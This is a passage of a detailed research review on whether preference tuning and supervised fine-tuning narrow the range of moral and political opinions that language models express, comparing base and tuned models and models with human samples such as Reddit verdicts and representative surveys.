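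The right method depends on the claim. A stated distribution is evidence of what the model has learned about public opinion, but it gives little evidence about default collapse, which concerns the answers users get when they simply ask. GPT-4 could accurately estimate that 34 percent of people hold some view and still never express that view itself.

### Similar wording and similar stance

Free-text answers come closest to ordinary use, but researchers can't calculate a distance until they have decided which replies count as the same. People or an AI model can sort the replies by position. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) proposed a measure that needs no categories. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other. A human text counts as covered if at least one model text lies within a set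 radius of it. The radius is the median distance between a human text and its 15th-nearest human neighbour.

The measure produces two figures. Coverage is the share of human texts that lie near some model text, and the in-boundary rate is the share of model texts that lie near some human text. In the paper's example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. They cover three of the four human answers, and two of the three lie near a human answer.

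Yang and colleagues also measured how well a second group of people covered the first, using samples of equal size. On the full rope task, the second group covered 89 percent of the first group's answers, while five tuned models averaged 21 percent at a temperature of 0.3 and 50 percent at 1.0. For short pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction, the second group again covered 89 percent, and the models averaged 40 percent at the lower temperature and 53 percent at the higher. The models' texts fell within the boundary slightly more often than people's did, so the models gave plausible answers but missed many others, especially the unusual ones. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the gap.

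The first of two problems with applying the measure to moral opinions would be that nearby texts may not share a stance. Two people and two AI models checked a sample of the matches. They rated 77 percent of covered pairs in the rope task as clearly similar in use, but in fan fiction only 52 percent as clearly similar in theme and 32 percent in events. They didn't check for stance, because these tasks have none. Two essays on assisted dying, one for and one against, could easily be close together because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A formal essay and a blunt comment on the same side could be far apart. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people who held a view whether a reply represented it.

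The second problem is that coverage ignores frequency. If a public splits 60/30/10 on assisted dying and a model's replies split 97/2/1, a large enough sample of replies will cover all three views, even though the model rarely expresses two of them. The measure is therefore closer to Overton pluralism across many replies than to the distributional pluralism named in the paper's subtitle.

### Checks for a sound comparison

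A sound comparison shuffles the answer options, uses several phrasings, and reports the variation within each version of the question as well as the average. It includes both entropy and distance from the public's answers, because a model can match the public's entropy while favoring different answers, or score a modest distance without reflecting any information about public opinion. The distance is also hard to interpret without reference points.

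In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) score how well models predict people's answers in 20 datasets. A perfect match scores 100, and a uniform distribution scores zero. On the education question alone, a model that always chose the top answer would score about −22. Of the 45 models they tested, ten scored below zero overall, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.

Meister and colleagues calculated that, because of sampling noise, 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would still differ from it by a total variation of 0.115 on average. A model that came this close on 30 samples would be doing as well as could be expected.

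Base and tuned models should face the same test as far as possible. Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities for base models and stated distributions for tuned ones, because each kind of model did best that way. That is reasonable for finding out how well each can predict people. But it compares one model's samples with another's estimates, so it is a poor way to learn how tuning changes the answers a model gives by default.

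The uniform baseline matters most when entropy falls after tuning. If the base model was closer to the public than a uniform distribution was, and its entropy tended to be higher on questions where the public's was higher, then tuning probably removed a real spread of opinion. If the base model was no closer to the public than a uniform distribution was, entropy may have fallen simply because the tuned model learned to interpret the question.

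## Tuned models compared with the base models they came from

In the first large comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put the OpinionQA questions to nine commercial models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and five had been tuned in some way on human feedback. The companies had published so little about their training that the researchers couldn't rule out some tuning in the supposed base models.

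### The first survey comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues used Wasserstein distance to score how closely each model's answers matched those of different groups of Americans, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the model's answer distribution matches the group's on every question. Below are some of the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, a later model tuned with reinforcement learning.

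| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the tuned model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. The paper describes this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, which is correct about how the groups rank. But the score for liberals also fell, from 0.774 to 0.721, so the base model matched the spread of liberal opinion better than the tuned model did.

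The answers of the tuned model, text-davinci-003, were too concentrated to match any group well. It typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single option, such as approving of Joe Biden, then the US president. Santurkar and colleagues also sharpened each political group's distribution of answers until the most popular answer dominated, and found that the model's answers tended to resemble the sharpened versions for liberals and moderates.

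AI21's tuned model differed little from the company's similarly named base model. It scored 0.804 with moderates, against 0.810 for the base model, and it resembled the same groups as the base models did. The base models didn't resemble the public closely either. All 60 demographic groups in the data were closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of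 Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

One of their examples is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.8 percent. It gave "Depends on the situation" 67.3 percent, so its probability was less concentrated on one answer than it was for the democracy question.

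Durmus and colleagues didn't test a base model, so they couldn't show that tuning made the model's answers more concentrated. They did vary the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, but a model can keep resembling the same countries while its answers become more concentrated. Later work also lacks comparisons with base models. *Emulate or Estimate?*, an August 2026 comparison of base and post-trained models, reviews studies in which models give similar answers whatever identity a prompt assigns them, and notes that these studies mostly or entirely tested post-trained models.

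### Base and tuned versions on the same questions

Sorensen and colleagues made the missing comparison for 741 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions. Each prompt opened with three example questions, with randomly chosen answers, to show the models the required format. They averaged the results over five prompts. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and the US public's, along with the average entropy of each model's answers. The US public's entropy was 0.99 on the same scale.

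| Base and tuned model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B and its instruct version | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
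| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

The distance rose in every row, though only slightly for Alpaca and GPT-3.5. Entropy fell in every row. The base models spread their answers more widely than Americans do, and all the tuned models except Alpaca spread theirs less widely.

The one exception was GPT-3.5 on a 120-item personality questionnaire, where it was closer to human answers than its base model was, with a distance of 0.44 compared with 0.60. Every other tuned model was further from human answers on that questionnaire than its base model. Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about the GPT-3 results in general, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and it was hard to confirm that davinci-002, which they used as the base, was the starting point for GPT-3.5.

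The answer-order objection is that base models may look representative only because they are close to guessing, and it weakens the distance figures considerably. To show how much, Sorensen and colleagues ran a control that randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the possible answers, which leaves the entropy unchanged but breaks any link with the answers people favour. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from Americans rose from 0.37 to 0.51 in the base model and from 0.53 to 0.67 in the tuned one. Both versions had therefore picked up something about which answers were popular, to about the same degree.

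But even with its answers scrambled, the base model, at 0.51, was slightly closer to Americans than the tuned model was with its answers intact. The same is true of Llama 2 7B, Gemma, and the pair LLaMA and Tulu. The rise from 0.37 to 0.53 is therefore poor evidence that tuning destroyed an accurate picture of public opinion. Some of the apparent knowledge of popular answers may not even be real, because the five prompts varied the examples but not the order of the options.

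Santurkar's team repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their results held up. This suggests the finding doesn't depend on one particular order, but it doesn't rule out that the base models were guessing.

The fall in entropy is harder to dismiss, although if the answers were always in the same order, it could reflect a preference for an answer letter rather than an opinion. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used yes-or-no questions, which have no answer letters, to test how well models predict political candidates' answers. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55 percent, and the tuned version 50 percent. But the tuned version's probability varied much more from case to case, by 41 points either way compared with 9 for the base version.

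If those figures are standard deviations, two draws from the base model on the same question would disagree about 48 percent of the time, compared with about 16 percent for the tuned model. That is a large loss of variety, but the base model was close to an even split on nearly every question, which looks more like a failure to tell the questions apart than a sign of divided opinion. Tuning also generally made the predictions more accurate. Base models aren't always varied. The base version of OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, answered "no" all 1,222 times.

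Hu and colleagues found in *SimBench* that tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. Their causal analysis found that tuning helps by improving instruction-following and hurts by lowering entropy. The harm should matter most on contested moral questions, since these divide people.

A base model may have moral concepts even if it answers surveys poorly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the internal activity of seven base models and their tuned versions separated text about each of five moral concerns. The concerns came from a psychological theory and included care and loyalty. The activity separated the text for all five concerns in all seven base models, and post-training altered this existing structure without creating it.

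### Preference tuning on top of imitation

The survey comparisons mostly measure the combined effect of all post-training. Sorensen and colleagues list Alpaca and Tulu as models trained only on example answers, without preference tuning. The distance between Tulu's answers and Americans' answers still rose by 0.14, about as much as it did for the Llama 2 chat models after RLHF. Training on examples alone can therefore narrow a model's answers. Alpaca started from the same base model as Tulu and narrowed far less, so the choice of examples seems to matter a lot.

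Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to isolating preference tuning. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each. In most pairs, one model had learned from example answers and the other had also gone through preference tuning. They turned each model into a simulated population, either by raising the temperature or by varying the text before the question. Some texts described an imaginary American's race, gender, home town, age and job.

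In one task, each of 150 simulated people chose a colour for each of 199 words, twice. If one simulated person's two choices differ as much as the choices of two separate people, the "population" is effectively one noisy individual repeated 150 times. Real people differed more from each other than from themselves and scored 15.82 on the researchers' measure of this gap. No model reached that score. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, which was statistically clear but small compared with the human score.

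In the second task, people and models judged which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more like a third. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered it by 0.08 in the models, which also did not disagree more about politicians than about animals, as people did. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may target political subjects during tuning.

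The study's model pairs don't isolate the effect of preference tuning as cleanly as its design suggests. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr were trained separately from the same base model, so they differ in the example answers they learned from as well as in preference tuning. Unlike the general pattern, the Gemma pair showed no consistent loss, possibly because its supposedly unaligned model was Google's instruct version, which Sorensen and colleagues list as trained with RLHF. The study had one true base model, Llama 2, but it gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from both tasks.

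### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Versions of Olmo 3 from between the training stages are public, so Karouzos and colleagues could see at which stage the variety disappears. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all produced from one base model through three lines of training.

The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, using examples from two other AI models. The Instruct line answers directly and learns from a broader set of sources. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

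The researchers used 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and programming to news summaries, stories and value-laden conversation. They measured diversity mainly as the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers to each prompt, after removing any written reasoning. The table shows how each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
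|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The two assistant lines end up with nearly the same variety, but they lose it at different stages. Almost all of the Think line's loss happens during imitation. DPO appears to remove much more in the Instruct line, which had more variety left to lose. The Instruct line's 38 percent is a net figure, because its SFT stage began from the Think model, which had already lost 62 percent. Training on the broader examples restored some of that variety.

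One of the tasks used 500 prompts from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots that includes many about values and controversial subjects. Here are the average distances between answers to those prompts:

| Line | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Instruct | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

Both lines lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity. SFT accounts for about 97 percent of that loss in the Think line and 84 percent in the Instruct line. The RL-Zero models kept 90 to 98 percent of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning need not cause the collapse, at least with the rewards used here.

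Preference tuning with DPO also removed about a third of the diversity that the Instruct line still had on PRISM. No line applied DPO directly to the base model, so the study can't show what effect DPO would have had if it had come first. The example answers that Olmo 3 learned to imitate came largely from other companies' assistants, including GPT-4, that had already been preference-tuned. Some of the diversity Olmo 3 lost through imitation may therefore be due to those assistants' preference tuning.

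In the Think line, diversity fell by 78 percent on PRISM and by 80 percent on a news summarization task. The fall on PRISM is therefore not a sign that the training suppressed contested views in particular. Karouzos and colleagues say the Think line lost the most diversity on value-laden tasks, but the news result in their own table is a counterexample.

For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers worked out how much of the fall in variety came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10 percent of the fall on one set of programming problems, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. The fall on PRISM can't be split this way, but an AI judge preferred the replies of both finished assistants to the base model's more than 80 percent of the time, so part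 of the base model's variety was probably poor or irrelevant text.

### Similar replies, contradictory positions

Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one text implies or contradicts another, which is useful because embedding distance is a poor measure of moral stance. A score of 0 means that a model's answers all imply one another, and a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs implication. On PRISM, the finished Instruct model scored below 1, while the Think model stayed above 1, even though its answers had converged just as much by embedding distance.

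The two results are compatible, because replies that give opposite advice can still share most of their wording. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model's written reasoning preserves logical differences between its answers. The model might reason to different verdicts on different occasions but present them all in the style it learned from the same two teachers.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of stances or just incoherence. The contradictions could also be an artifact of the classifier, which compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two balanced essays that make the same arguments in a different order could therefore be classified as contradictory.

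Low diversity is just as ambiguous, because sixteen replies that each survey the same range of opinion would be similar to one another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the variety lost between replies reappears within individual replies of this kind.

Written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the convergence, since turning it off restores little of the variety. When the finished Think model answered without reasoning, its average distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

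### Evidence about moral views in particular

The Olmo 3 results, even those on PRISM, describe text in general, and the colour and animal tasks don't involve morality. The opinion surveys do include moral questions, such as whether divorce is acceptable, but the published averages combine them with questions about the economy and Barack Obama's record. Less evidence deals with values alone, and its results are more mixed.

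*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models took on value questions during post-training. SFT largely set these stances, and they persisted through the later stages. Preference tuning on widely used datasets changed them little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs of answers with sharply different values, preference tuning did override the earlier stances. Like the Olmo 3 results, these findings suggest that ordinary preference tuning mostly reinforces stances already learned by imitation. But they mainly concern which stances a model takes, and a model's most likely answer can stay the same while its probability rises sharply.

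*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of several models on questionnaires about values and personality. Scores for benevolence, agreeableness and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the rating scale. Tuning changed the typical answer, but the scores don't show whether repeated answers also became more alike.

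Tuning sometimes adds an answer the base model rarely gave. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) examined models' stances on politicians' social media posts and found that neutral responses increased after tuning in all three model families it compared, from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. The study also tested how well a model's stances agreed across several prompts. In Gemma, agreement fell from 60.8 to 49.5 percent after tuning, but it stayed almost the same, at about 68 percent, when neutral and unsure responses were excluded. In Qwen, agreement fell slightly with those responses included and rose from 63 to 70 percent without them. Whether tuning seems to make political stances more uniform can therefore depend on how researchers treat neutral responses.

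*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of little or no narrowing. Nair and Wang compared base and tuned versions of five models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, and on 63 questions from OpinionQA. They asked each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma or question, starting with those that reflected the values the model ranked highest. GPT-4o then labelled every argument with the values it expressed, from a list of 301.

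Nair and Wang measured diversity by gathering all the arguments that expressed a given value and running them through an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher ratio of original to compressed length means less diversity. In most cases, tuning barely changed the ratio. The researchers conclude that tuning can preserve the nuances associated with a value, and that the loss of diversity is much smaller than earlier studies found among answers to a single question.

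The two kinds of result don't conflict. Arguments for honesty from hundreds of different dilemmas will vary because the dilemmas do, even if the model's verdict on each dilemma never changes. Compression detects repeated strings of text, not repeated stances. The instruction to produce a fixed number of different arguments would also help maintain variety.

In another experiment in the same paper, Nair and Wang sampled ten long replies to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and checked whether the models put the same values first each time. The tuned models still produced varied arguments, but they generally ordered values more consistently than before tuning, and the increase was larger on the everyday dilemmas than on the survey questions.

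## Tuned models compared with people on moral dilemmas

A tuned model's answers may be narrower than people's for reasons other than tuning. Its training text may have left out some views, or its base model may have matched people's answers no better. Comparing the tuned model with people shows whether its users get the range of human opinion, which matters whatever the cause. Testing whether tuning narrowed the model's answers also requires comparing it with its base model.

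Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a range of models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, most models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice flipped when the question was reworded. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning probably caused both biases. Both biases shift the typical answer, but a model with either one could still vary its replies.

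Without that second comparison, we can only guess at the cause. For example, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that newer models give more decisive moral answers than earlier ones. Older models such as Llama 2 7B Chat often gave a moral choice a probability between 25 and 75 percent, while GPT-5.1 and other recent models were usually close to 0 or 100. The paper suggests that intensive preference tuning is the likely reason, but Llama 2 7B Chat was also trained with RLHF, and the newer models differ from it in size and training data too.

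### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

The most detailed comparison of verdicts is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026). Its dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they behaved badly. One poster had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Commenters reply with a verdict and a reason.

The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models learn from Reddit and may have memorized some of its verdicts, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post as a neutral account. They kept only the 7 percent that the same model, asked three times, never identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

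Ten models then each judged every dilemma "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as people had, at a temperature of 1. The gap is the absolute difference between the share of people's judgments that were "acceptable" and the share of the model's. If 60 percent of people's judgments and 90 percent of the model's were "acceptable", the gap is 0.30. With only two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance.

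The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 0.25, and the best of these, o1, had 0.23. A panel that took each judgement from one of the ten models, chosen at random, had a smaller average gap of 0.22.

These averages are hard to interpret because the paper gives no reference points. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of agreement, from 50–60 percent of commenters on the same side to 90–100 percent. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would a program that tossed a fair coin every time.

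The results at each level of agreement are more informative. The models were close to people where more than 90 percent of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. The coin-tossing program would do well on those dilemmas, while the program that always sided with the majority would be off by about 0.45. The models resemble the majority program but are less extreme. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that a model gives the same verdict in 84 percent of its replies.

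*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on who should receive a transplant. Models could appear aligned with people in clear cases but diverged sharply from them in contested ones. Default collapse should produce a similar pattern.

Pooling the ten models reduced their average gap of 0.29 by only a quarter. If they had all erred in the same direction on every dilemma, the panel's gap would also have been about 0.29, so the models do disagree with one another to some extent.

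### What the Reddit comparison can't settle

Reddit commenters are an unusual group to compare models with. Russo and colleagues describe them as people who are online and comfortable discussing personal matters in public, and whose verdicts probably reflect Western, English-speaking norms. The forum may also have biases. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites research in which male and older posters were more likely to receive negative verdicts.

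The researchers told models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders, chosen to match the commenters, and the gap was 0.29. It was 0.27 when they inferred each commenter's age, gender and politics from the other forums that person used. Neither gap was smaller than the one for OpenAI's models without such instructions. This suggests that demographics don't explain the gap, unless the models are bad at playing these roles.

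Allowing only two verdicts is a more serious limit. The forum has five, as Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of the paper. A commenter can clear the poster, blame the poster, blame everyone, blame nobody, or ask for more information. The researchers dropped the last three, which made up only 1.4 percent of comments, so including them would hardly change the human figures. It might change the models' figures a lot, because tuned models often argue both sides when nobody forces them to choose, as Röttger and colleagues found with the Political Compass Test. In this study, a model that would have blamed everyone had to either clear or blame the poster.

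The verdicts may also depend on the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models assigned blame differently when the dilemma was told from another point of view, or when the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict. These changes were concentrated in borderline cases. Russo and colleagues always asked for the verdict first, so their measurements are probably least stable on the divided dilemmas, where the gap is largest.

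Another difficulty is that the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones. When the researchers quizzed readers on the facts of the story, those who had read the rewritten version gave the usual answer of those who had read the original 86 to 92 percent of the time. Nobody asked people for moral verdicts on the rewritten versions, so lost detail could account for some of the gap. Rewriting did nearly eliminate one distortion, the models' tendency to side with the poster even when more than 90 percent of commenters didn't.

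It is also unclear which verdict the models tend to give. The first version of the paper says that they usually defaulted to "acceptable" on divided dilemmas, but the published version leaves this out. The first version also reports that 63 percent of commenters' verdicts cleared the poster and 27 percent blamed them, while the published version reverses these figures.

The study compares one model answering 32 times with 32 different people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) notes that more responses from the same model are "repeated samples from one system", not independent respondents. A single commenter asked the same question 32 times would probably repeat one verdict too. The gap therefore shows that people who all consult the same model would hear less disagreement than if they each asked a different person, but it doesn't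 show that a model is more rigid than a person.

### The values given as reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. An AI tool extracted 3,783 different expressions of value, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", from their explanations. The researchers grouped these into 60 values with the help of GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers.

Nine of the ten most commonly cited values were the same for models and people, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's.

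The difference is smaller within each dilemma, where the normalized entropy of the values cited averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. People's reasons evidently vary more than models' do, both from one dilemma to the next and among people judging the same one.

The paper's list of values that models neglect is harder to reconcile with these figures. Inclusivity tops the list, yet people mentioned it only 41 percent more often than models did. Values outside the top ten make up about 65 percent of people's mentions and 18 percent of the models', so some of them should show a much larger difference. The figures are consistent if the list compares raw counts and the models named at least two and a half times as many values in total as people did. In that case, the models would mostly cite a few familiar values in their reasons, but they wouldn't necessarily omit the others.

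*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with human annotators on 500 moral test items and found that they could agree closely on verdicts while differing in their moral grounds. The study used only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background.

### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues proposed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It leaves the model's weights alone and works in four steps:

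1. Count how often people cite each of the 60 values across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these frequencies for the topic of the dilemma, using a probability distribution (a Dirichlet distribution) whose single setting controls how far a topic may depart from the overall pattern.
3. Draw a separate profile for each reply the model will give, for instance three values with a weight for each.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma according to that profile.

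The models' verdicts changed, even though the profiles contain no verdicts and a model could have kept its original judgement and justified it with different values. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the panel to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral concerns, brought no improvement.

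The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers tried five settings for the second step and reported the best. The gap was 8 points at that setting but between 12 and 18 at the others. On 300 dilemmas that they hadn't used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, which is probably a better estimate.

The 5-point difference also looks too small. Even if a model's probabilities matched the commenters' split exactly, the split among 32 random replies to an evenly divided dilemma would differ from it by about 7 points on average. Perhaps the researchers averaged over dilemmas before taking the difference, which would let errors in opposite directions cancel out.

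Another version combined several profiles into one reply, since most users ask only once. In a test, 100 people each compared a combined reply with an ordinary one for five dilemmas. They rated the combined replies more pluralistic, at 4.46 compared with 4.11 on a seven-point scale, and preferred them overall in 51.6 percent of comparisons. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, but a split of 258 to 242 could easily be due to chance.

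The method shows that tuned models can give verdicts that vary more like people's when someone supplies a range of values. That variation comes from the human data, however, and users who just ask for advice won't get it.

### A representative sample

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, avoided some of the problems with Reddit. They recruited 727 Americans, representative of the country by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Four tuned models rated each scenario 500 times at a temperature of 1.

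The models' average ratings followed people's closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.97, but the spread of their ratings did not. The researchers then asked the models to estimate what share of people would choose each rating. They repeated the exercise with 36 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries, this time with GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. The table gives total variation distances from the human answers, with the countries pooled for the family questions.

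| Model | Questions | Repeated answers | Estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Moral scenarios | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Moral scenarios | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | Moral scenarios | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Moral scenarios | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | Family values | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Family values | 0.55 | 0.24 |

A model that always gave the same rating would score 0.54 if 46 percent of people had chosen that rating. These distances aren't comparable with the Reddit gaps, because answers can differ in more ways with nine possible ratings than with two verdicts.

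Estimating the shares roughly halved GPT-5's distance from people's ratings. It reduced Qwen's distance much less, and Qwen gave usable estimates for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. GPT-5 also partly predicted which scenarios people disagreed on, as its estimates of the spread of ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the real spread.

Dillion and colleagues conclude that the apparent narrowness of models' moral judgements comes partly from how researchers question them and partly from real limitations. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to predict people. But for the moral scenarios, only the repeated answers were the models' own ratings, and those stayed narrow. On the family questions, even when the researchers told the models to answer as one randomly selected participant, the repeated answers were far too concentrated.

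The better sample therefore supports the main finding from Reddit, that repeated answers from a tuned model vary much less than people's. Like the Reddit data, it doesn't show whether tuning causes the difference, because none of the results compare a tuned model with its base version.

### The manner of advice

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied the tone of language models' advice in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. Their results don't show what moral verdicts the models give, because a gentle reply can still tell someone they were wrong, and two equally gentle replies can recommend opposite things.

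Replies fell into five styles, based on ratings of how comforting or challenging they were and how far they supported the person's own informed choice and grasp of reality. A "Healer" comforts constructively, and a "Stoic" challenges constructively. An "Enabler" comforts without helping the person think, a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward, and a "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

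Kumar and colleagues took 1,280 situations from Reddit, covering 14 kinds of advice, and compared replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human replies that the forums' users had rated highly. An AI judge classed 91.3 to 99.8 percent of the models' replies as Healer, compared with 46.2 percent of the human replies. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing persona collapse. The size of the difference varied with other AI judges, but the models' share remained higher.

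This comparison is also between one model and many people. The human replies come from different commenters on forums with different customs, so they don't show that any one adviser is that flexible. The models also weren't given the name of the forum each situation came from.

Unlike the Reddit study of verdicts, this one followed a model through its training. On a larger set of 1,652 situations, Healer replies rose from 26.9 percent for the Olmo 3 base model to 70.2 percent after SFT and 78.2 percent after DPO, then fell to 74.0 percent in the final Instruct model. Most of the rise came during SFT, as did most of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in the same family of models. Healer replies became more common according to all three AI judges, but the overall variety of styles declined according to only one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of each training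 method, since each stage started from the previous one.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the finished model to imitate the human replies. Its replies became as varied as the human ones, but their quality fell. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57 to 68 percent of the imitations were Doomer replies. In a blinded test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitating models above the original only about a quarter of the time, whether judging what the person would want now or what would help in the longer term.

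The researchers got better results by having the model write its own advice, training it on the replies closest to the human style, and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded quality. In 56.3 percent of comparisons, a second group of 159 raters expected the new model's advice to help more in the longer term than the original model's. They were evenly divided on which the person would prefer at first, and thought the new model's advice slightly more likely to do harm.

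## Why preference tuning concentrates opinion

The preference data largely determine which view a tuned model favours, but how strongly it favours that view depends mostly on the training objective. The objective can turn a slight lead among annotators (the people or AI models that compare answers) into near-certainty. With a realistic training setting, annotators who split 58 to 42 in favour of assisted dying could produce a model that favours it in 96 replies out of 100. Such a lopsided result therefore doesn't show that the annotators nearly all agreed.

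### From a slight majority to near-certainty

RLHF raises the average reward of a model's answers while penalizing it for moving away from the model it started from. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the quantity to maximize as

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger β (beta) means a weaker penalty. Many papers put β in front of the penalty, which reverses its meaning, but all the values below follow Dierking and colleagues' version. The best possible solution is

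tuned probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

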